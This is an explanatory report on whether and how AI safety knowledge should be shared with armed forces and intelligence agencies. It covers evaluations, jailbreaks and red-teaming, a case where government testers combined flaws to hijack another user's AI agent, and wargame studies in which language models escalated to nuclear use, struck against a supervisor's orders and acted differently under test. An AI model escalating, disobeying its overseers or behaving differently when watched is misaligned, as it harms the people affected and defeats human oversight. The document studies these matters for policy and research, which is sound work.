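# Sharing AI safety knowledge with military and security users

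## What counts as safety-relevant AI knowledge, and who wants it?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people misuse them, and what developers can do about both. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors want much of what this research has produced. They buy AI systems and need to know when those systems break. They also face opponents who use AI, and some want to attack those opponents' systems or use AI for targeting and surveillance. Researchers and companies disagree about how much to teach these users, because knowledge that makes a military system more dependable may also make it more dangerous to the people it is used against.

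Safety-relevant AI knowledge covers how AI systems fail or can be misused, and how to test for and prevent these problems. A defence and security customer is any armed force, defence ministry, intelligence or security agency, or contractor to one of these that buys or receives AI systems or advice. In the United States, the demand is official. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in military and intelligence agencies, orders standard test methods and a curriculum for staff.

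### How developers build, test and restrain a model

Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers make them. A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with the finished weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

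Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad information. Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on examples from a chosen field, or reward the answers they want and penalise the others. The military term for this kind of influence is steerability, which the White House defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Whoever trains the model chooses those objectives, so much the same methods could teach it to decline a request for a bomb recipe or to carry out an officer's order without objection.

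A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. Two examples are training the model to refuse and adding a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Neither is reliable, because users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A successful trick like this is called a jailbreak. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

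An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Others look for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, a group of people acts as an adversary and looks for weaknesses, adapting its attacks to the system. These methods do not show for certain how a model will behave in use. Test scores often overstate practical performance, some models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently, and a red team may find nothing because it had too little time or access. Anyone who wants assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to work around those gaps.

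### Six kinds of knowledge

General awareness of risks is the easiest kind of safety knowledge to share. Automation bias, for example, is the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An officer with no technical training can learn about it in an afternoon and start asking better questions about a system that proposes decisions. Nearly all knowledge of this kind is already public.

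Evaluation results show a customer what a particular system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This result would help a defence ministry judge how urgently to repair its own code, but it would barely help someone build such an agent. It also goes out of date as soon as a better agent appears.

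Evaluation methods and test sets are the questions, simulated tasks and scoring code used to produce such results. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a public example. Sharing a test set widely can ruin it, because a high score no longer means much if developers have trained the model on the questions. That is a scientific reason to keep some tests private. For tests about weapons there is also a security reason, since a good set of questions about making a weapon is also a list of what a weapon-maker has to know.

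Knowledge of safeguards and training methods covers how developers make a model refuse requests, how they filter its output, and how they remove dangerous material from its training data. In 2025 OpenAI gave unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, according to CyberScoop, a computer security news site. The testers were looking for ways around the measures against biological misuse. They needed to know how those measures worked, as would anyone trying to get around them to cause harm.

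Unpublished weaknesses are even more sensitive. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers then combined them with a known technique for hijacking AI systems and could take over another user's agent about half the time. CAISI reported the problem privately, and OpenAI says it fixed it within one business day. Knowing about those particular flaws was of little use after the fix, but the idea of combining ordinary software bugs with AI-specific tricks stays useful for longer.

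People learn tacit skill only by being taught or by working alongside someone who has it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the standard definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied the history of nuclear weapons: explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and passed on in documents and files, whereas tacit knowledge has not been put into that form and perhaps cannot be. The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated its importance. According to an article in The Independent, Edward Teller recalled a colleague advising him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi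 concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, and reviving them later would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

Much of the skill in testing AI also seems to lie with the people who do it. The results of red-teaming depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they try, and researchers have questioned whether the method gives reproducible results at all. The parallel with bomb design is limited, though, because testers often turn what they know into code, which can be copied perfectly.

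Teaching can already count as a form of supply under European export law. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines "technical assistance" to include instruction, training and the "transmission of working knowledge or skills". EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, lists such assistance alongside exports of goods among the things the regulation controls.

### Knowledge and access

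A developer that provides a model through an online service can monitor, limit and end a customer's use of it, but nobody can do that with knowledge once it is shared. When OpenAI worked with UK AISI in 2025, it also supplied test versions of its models without their guardrails, which specialists would call models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could withdraw those versions the next day, but the testers would keep what they had learned from them and take it to their next jobs.

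The line is unclear in two cases. The first is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such models "cannot be recalled once released", and their safeguards are easier to remove. Publishing a model is therefore like publishing knowledge, whatever the licence terms. The second is distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A customer who can only ask questions can, over time, copy part of what the model can do. Structured access, which lets people use a model or a finding under controlled conditions without handing it over, has to deal with both problems.

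### What the customers are trying to do

The first aim is to check the systems they buy. Defence ministries have said for years that they want this. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared these principles with the views of six allies and warned that forces with different standards might be unable to operate together. Since then the buyers have come to depend on a handful of companies. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away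 from". A buyer in that position needs evaluation results and, even more, the methods and skill to produce its own.

Defending against an enemy's AI requires different safety knowledge. State-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, so a cyber command wants to know what foreign models can do and how to recognise their use from outside. Much of this is intelligence work on models the command may never have access to.

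A military or security user that wants to attack an opponent's AI needs weaknesses that stay unfixed, whereas a safety researcher looks for flaws to get them fixed. The user's interest in keeping flaws open may also conflict with the interests of others in the same organisation. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026), the American and Chinese militaries both reportedly use Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. If two opposing forces build on the same model, an agency that keeps a flaw secret so it can exploit it also leaves its own side exposed.

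Users who apply AI to selecting targets or watching people want the system to be accurate and obedient, and may regard a trained refusal as a defect. Knowledge of post-training and safeguards matters most for these uses, because it includes how to add and remove restraints.

One organisation can hold all four aims, so a researcher who briefs an armed force on testing cannot assume that only its testers will read the slides. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is civilian, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives its purpose as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems. Neither aim is military, but "governments" could include military and security users.

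### Dual use and information hazards

"Dual use" has a narrow meaning and a broad one, and people in this debate switch between them. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s used it for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also serve peaceful purposes. Arms-control officials still use the narrow meaning, which is technology with both civilian and military uses. The broad meaning, common in wider discussions, covers anything with a good or harmless primary purpose and a harmful secondary one that its makers did not intend. For example, Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, to build attack drones. Betaflight is dual use in the narrow sense whatever one thinks of the war, but to apply the broad sense, someone first has to decide whether the drones do the relevant kind of harm. Righetti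 and Boulanin use the broad meaning but add that military use is not necessarily misuse. Both senses matter for safety knowledge, so dual use here means usable for a protective or civilian purpose and also for a harmful or military one.

The other main concept is the information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several ways this can happen. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, may be dangerous. A general idea may be enough, because a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. Even a publicly available fact may become more dangerous when an expert points to it, because this helps an adversary choose among a vast number of possible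 attacks. Attempts to suppress information can backfire for the same reason, since they signal that it is worth having.

Bostrom's clearest example of what he called an enemy hazard comes from military research. A state develops a weapon, spies or observers take the design abroad, and the state's soldiers later face the same weapon. He suggested that the United States might do well not to press ahead with electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, because few countries rely on electronics so heavily. By the same reasoning, the armed force that relies most on AI has the most to lose when methods of attacking AI spread.

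Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes information that enables someone to harm rightly, such as when police learn a criminal's whereabouts. Whether teaching an army about AI creates an information hazard therefore depends partly on what one thinks the army will do and whether it will be right to do it. The dispute over military audiences depends on this question, and two people can disagree about it even if they agree on every technical fact. Bostrom also did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so showing that a finding is hazardous is not enough to show that anyone should withhold it.

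### Three aims that conflict

Many researchers want openness because they think it makes AI safer. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) reported on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists and argued that open models and tools improve safety because outsiders can examine them and fix the problems they find. They borrowed an argument from computer security, where defenders have generally gained more than attackers from the publication of security tools, partly because determined attackers get the tools anyway. The participants came largely from organisations that favour open models, and the paper argues for openness more than it tests whether openness improves safety. Still, openness does let outsiders look for flaws that otherwise only the company could find.

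Preventing misuse is a reason to restrict sharing, but the restriction can be partial. Righetti and Boulanin describe options between open and closed, from leaving out problematic details to giving access only to vetted users. But all of these options reduce the number of people who can check the work.

The remaining aim is to help those who will deploy AI anyway to use it safely. If an army will field a system whether or not researchers approve, the people near that system may be better off if its operators know how it fails. This is an argument for sharing safety knowledge even with users whom researchers would not have chosen to help.

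Suppose a researcher discovers a kind of input that makes a widely used open-weight model ignore its instructions. If she publishes, other researchers can confirm the flaw and work on a remedy, but attackers can read the paper too, and the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. If she tells only the developer, an army that runs its own copy may keep trusting it. If she briefs the army privately, its testers can protect the system, but its offensive units also learn a new way to attack other people's systems.

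## What would a military do better with this knowledge?

An armed force has to decide whether to buy an AI system, how to test it, how to train its users, and which uses to forbid. The case for sharing safety knowledge is that officers who know how these systems fail will make all four decisions better. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which sorts through surveillance data to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the system gave senior commanders, in minutes, information that used to take hours or days.

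Militaries are also starting to use language models for planning. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter Moscow. If the model tends to suggest force, the officer needs to know that before the crisis starts. Researchers have good evidence that models can fail this way, but much less evidence that officers who learn about the problem behave more safely.

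### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the evidence comes from wargames in which language models play the countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base) and three opening situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated in some form, with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a country launched nuclear weapons.

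GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only one of the five whose developer had not trained it on human ratings of its answers, which suggests that post-training affects how a model handles a crisis. These models are now old, but the position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 12 later ones. In that experiment, models carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

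Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, a random accident made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

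In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

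The rules of Payne's game partly explain this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss, because the same rules applied with and without them. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects, and 21 games is a small sample.

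The language of a conversation can matter as much as a deadline. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fixed story. They advised a nuclear-armed country whose rival could not retaliate, so a launch always guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Each model faced each situation 30 times in each of four languages. These are the launch rates for four of the models when their country was already winning and did not need to strike:

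| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs. When told to reason in Japanese with the same prompt, it launched in 37%. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings explains the difference, but could not inspect the training data to check. Whatever the cause, a defence ministry that tested Gemini Pro 3.1 in English and then gave it to French-speaking staff would have seen a launch rate about half the rate in actual use.

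*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of games. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

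In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended use in more than 2% of answers. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

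The most useful finding for a military is how often a model contradicted itself. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

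The multiple-choice format limits what we can conclude from these numbers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choices had left out. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, though Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame by Max Lamparth and others in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

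GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 experiments. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and went from passive to extremely aggressive in Payne's games when it faced a deadline. Its behavior varied too much for a single "escalation" score to describe, and a buyer who had read only one of the papers could have judged it either reckless or restrained.

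### What the findings could change

Simple changes can partly fix some of these failures. Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, ten times for each change they tried. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, they added fewer than 50 words telling the model to write private notes on de-escalation before it acted. The score fell by 57%, to 2.76, and the nuclear strikes stopped. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

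Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which goes further than their evidence. Nuclear strikes were already rare, with about six in total across the ten unmodified runs, so the absence of strikes in ten more runs is weak evidence that the risk has gone. Every version of the game still escalated. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the added words may have made the model overly cautious as well as peaceful. The experiment is still a good argument for sharing, because staff officers can use the remedy for free and without technical skill once they know about it.

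The main lesson for a buyer is to test models on the intended job. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers, so the choice of model matters there, but no pair differed significantly on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. Results on one subject also did not predict results on another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused arms-control agreements more often than most. A ministry also has to test the finished product, because the product's instructions, documents and tools may change how the model behaves. Jensen and colleagues warn against using their results as a shopping list, since a military could pick the model that most readily chooses force.

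Testers could ask each question many times, shuffle the options, change the country, add a deadline and work in every language that the staff will use. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues each found a failure that a single test in English with no deadline would have missed. Official testing programmes could adopt all of these changes without secret information, because the researchers have published their methods.

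The findings can also help a military decide which uses to forbid. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover the advice those humans receive. A defence ministry could let staff use a model to summarise reports but forbid them to ask it for military options in a nuclear crisis. Unstable answers are a good reason for such a rule, because an officer who asks once cannot know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice.

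### The people who read the advice

A good model can still contribute to a disaster if its users trust it too much, which is called automation bias, or too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) write in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that one factor was an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. The opposite happened in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

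Horowitz and Kahn studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, those with a little tended to trust it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those with the most. Participants' responses to the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

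If a little knowledge makes people overconfident, a short briefing on AI could make officers' judgement worse. The experiment does not prove that it would, because Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone. They compared people who already differed in their experience with AI, and people who seek out that experience may differ in other ways too. But the possibility is a reason to teach officers how a particular system fails and let them practise catching its errors, instead of giving them a general talk.

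In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets showed less automation bias and used the algorithm with better judgment. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to work with it, so this result is what one would expect if such teaching worked.

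The study comes closest to showing that training makes military users behave more safely, but the researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited finished the survey. The civilians had answered by mid-2023, almost two years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. Answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit is also very different from working in a command post under attack. A proper test would assign officers at random to a course on AI failures and measure, weeks later, how often they caught a system's mistakes.

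By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues describe the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited. They also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So an armed force that buys a more reliable system may need to train its operators harder, because they will see fewer mistakes and get out of the habit of checking.

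### The people in between

Most of this knowledge may be better aimed at the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation than at officers in general. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls these people integrators. It covers AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but the job is similar elsewhere. Integrators tell developers what the users need and where the system will run. They help make sure that the training data suits the task, fit the system in alongside other sources of intelligence, and plan how to shut it down. Users also have to learn what its output means. When something goes wrong, people usually blame the designers or the user and overlook everyone in between.

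Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from 1942. American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese code word "AF" meant Midway, so they broadcast a false report that the island was short of water. The Japanese then sent a message saying that AF was short of water, which confirmed the target of their coming attack. Müller and colleagues argue that better-taught users would have used several code words for the same place. They think most weaknesses in cryptography come from how people use it, and that the underlying mathematics is usually sound.

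Advice about war is harder to check than a code. A navy can discover that its code has failed when the enemy acts on a message, but nobody can rerun history to see whether a war was necessary. Integrators therefore cannot rely on learning from mistakes and need to know about likely failures in advance. An integrator who had read Touchent would test the system in the staff's language, and one who had read Payne would test it under time pressure. Integrators are a good audience for detailed findings because there are fewer of them than users and they can change the system, the instructions and the training. But Müller and colleagues argue from historical cases and from how organisations work, and do not measure whether better-informed integrators prevent errors.

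### The objection from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, think militaries should not learn safety from AI developers. Engineers have long had methods for safety-critical systems, such as nuclear reactors, whose failure can kill people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of these methods and weakened its meaning. If armed forces accept the weaker meaning, they may field systems that their own older standards would have rejected.

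The older approach owes much to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. He thought experts should estimate what might go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, but that in a democracy they should leave society to decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he compared with the ordinary risks of daily life. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers are supposed to remove hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and judge what remains against defined levels of acceptable risk.

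A safety engineer assessing a program that labels buildings in drone footage would start from the harm, such as a strike on a school, and work back to its possible causes: an old map, an unusual roof, or an operator who has stopped checking the labels after seeing the program be right a hundred times. She would then deal with each cause and show that the remaining risk was below a limit someone else had set beforehand. A typical model evaluation would measure how often the program labelled test pictures correctly. That is useful to the engineer, but it doesn't cover the map or the operator, and it doesn't set the score the program needs to reach.

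The crisis experiments have the same gap. Jensen and colleagues report that five answers agreed 43% of the time, but they do not say what level would be acceptable. Elbaum and Panter measured their 57% reduction against a model they chose because they expected it to escalate quickly, so the reduction does not show that the remaining escalation is tolerable. An official who wanted to buy a model could present either number as evidence of safety. Khlaaf and Myers West fear this, especially when talk of an arms race with China makes any delay look dangerous. They add that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so lower standards for weapons could eventually lead to lower standards for the infrastructure everyone uses.

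But evaluations can feed into the older method without replacing it. Engineers can guard only against hazards they have thought of. Nobody who had worked only on older military software would have listed "the staff speak French" or "the question mentions a deadline" as a cause of nuclear escalation, and researchers found these only by experimenting on language models. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI models to meet established assurance standards. To apply those standards, military engineers need to know how the models fail, and developers and AI researchers have much of that knowledge. The objection is therefore a better argument about how to share findings than about whether to share them. A researcher who briefs a military should say what a test did not cover and let people who answer to the public decide how much risk is acceptable.

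This reply works less well for general-purpose models, because safety engineering starts from a stated use, and nobody can list every hazard of a system that will answer any question. Khlaaf and Myers West would say that a system whose use nobody can specify should not pass, while others will conclude that the standards have to loosen. Rejecting the system seems right for decisions about lethal force. The same model could still draft supply reports, where mistakes do less harm and are easier to correct.

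Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the measure of acceptable risk, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a military that never compares people with machines may keep the more dangerous option. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, made an error that its machine did not. But averages can hide the fact that ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas analysts in ten command posts will usually make different ones. A military should not use human performance to set the acceptable level of risk, but it can use the comparison to help choose between options that meet that level.

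## How can safety knowledge do harm in military or intelligence hands?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can misuse findings that also help them buy and test AI sensibly. Safety knowledge can do harm in five main ways. An agency may attack someone else's system through a flaw that safety researchers found. Better reliability may let it field a weapon or surveillance system that used to fail too often. It may learn from test results which dangerous skills a model has. If it understands how safeguards work, it may find it easier to build a model without them. The material may also leak through a contractor or an ally to someone more dangerous.

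The only harm that counts against sharing is harm the recipient could not have caused without it. An intelligence agency with its own hackers gains little from a public paper on hacking, but may gain a lot from an engineer who explains how an unreleased product works.

### Attacking someone else's system

An agency that learns of a flaw from a researcher could use it against a rival or a private person before the developer repairs it. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that a government team with early access to a product can find serious flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this access helped the testers understand the product's architecture. A skilled attacker could have used the flaws they found to control the computers the agent had access to and to impersonate its user on other websites where the user had logged in.

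An intelligence service that discovered the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent could have kept them secret and used them to read a diplomat's email. Anyone could have used the product and looked for weaknesses, so CAISI's advantage over an ordinary attacker was its early access and what its team learned from it. The case shows that a government team can turn such flaws into a working attack, but not that any agency has used a safety researcher's finding this way. An agency that had done so would probably keep it secret.

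*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness, a rapid loss of performance when an AI system meets conditions outside its training data. One of its examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The model's owner could use this finding to retrain the model, but an opponent could use it to decide where to fight or how to disguise its vehicles.

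Specialists already know that models are brittle. The valuable information is which conditions make a particular system fail, and researchers can learn this only by testing the system or its underlying model. If the model's weights are public, an army can run those tests itself, and a briefing from researchers only saves it time. An army gains much more from learning about unpublished flaws in closed systems.

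### Making a system reliable enough to use

Unreliability is one reason people give for keeping AI out of certain weapons. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this. He also wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted. If that research had succeeded, it would have removed one of his grounds for refusing, although he also wanted proper oversight.

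The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote in March that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. This is consistent with unreliability having held back such use, but also with a secret programme.

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, can itself be a military capability. In one 2026 experiment, language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and a general has as much reason as a safety researcher to want to prevent this. The White House has told its agencies to prioritise research on steerability, which means much the same as alignment. A training method that makes a model obey a commander's order to stop may well also make it obey an order to fire. Some alignment researchers want models that refuse immoral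 orders, but the techniques they develop would work for other objectives too. A military would also gain practical skill in post-training from these techniques, and that skill is hard to buy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that militaries around the world have said they lack AI expertise.

But armies sometimes use weapons before they are reliable. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Turkey's Kargu-2, which can identify individual people by facial recognition, has appeared on battlefields in Libya, though governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such autonomous modes in combat. Without shared safety knowledge, an army may therefore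 use the same weapon and make more mistakes. Sharing probably makes the most difference for tasks that older software could not do, such as planning an operation or breaking into an unfamiliar network.

Surveillance also becomes more practical as errors fall. Suppose a program screens 300 million people and wrongly flags 1% of them as suspicious. That gives an agency three million innocent people to investigate, which makes the program useless. If researchers cut the error rate to 0.01%, the number falls to 30,000, which a large agency might manage. A safety researcher who stops models from mistaking one person for another or inventing facts helps make this possible.

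Amodei points out that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The White House memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, but Amodei worries about surveillance that the law still allows. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. Both warn about what agencies could do, and neither cites a programme that became workable because of safety research.

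### Do safer weapons get used more often?

People who say that safer weapons lead to more war often mean weapons that are safer for the soldiers who use them, rather than for the civilians near the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that when machines replace soldiers, fewer of a country's own people die, so its leaders risk less politically by starting a war. They expect more small clashes between equal powers, which could grow into large ones. They also expect less protest at home when a country invades a weaker one, which may turn to terrorism because it can no longer deter the invader by killing its troops.

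They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons harm no more civilians than conventional war does. Even then, they think the danger grows as the weapons improve, because better weapons can replace more soldiers. They support this with historical and political research but do not measure whether countries with such weapons fight more often.

Their argument applies only partly to safety knowledge. A drone protects its operator even if it hits the wrong house, while safety research mostly changes the chance of hitting the wrong house. Greater accuracy could still increase use, because a military lawyer might approve a strike near a school that she would have refused with a less accurate weapon. Amodei's refusal shows that reliability can affect what people will permit. There is little evidence of how large the effect is.

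The opposite claim is that more precise and controllable weapons save civilians. The White House memorandum says AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but gives no figures. The reasoning is sound if an army would have attacked anyway, because a more accurate weapon should then kill fewer bystanders and a controllable one lets a commander call off a mistaken attack.

Both claims can be true, because total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike. If an army carries out 100 strikes that each kill two civilians, 200 die. If a better system halves the deaths per strike but the army now strikes 250 times, 250 die. The system may still have saved lives overall if the extra strikes replaced artillery fire that would have killed more people.

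To decide between the claims, researchers would need to know when each military unit received the system and how many attacks of every kind the unit made before and after. Someone independent of the army would have to count the civilian deaths. Comparing these units with ones that received the system later would help separate the system's effect from changes in the war. Records of the strikes officers rejected, with their reasons, would show whether better reliability led officers to approve more strikes.

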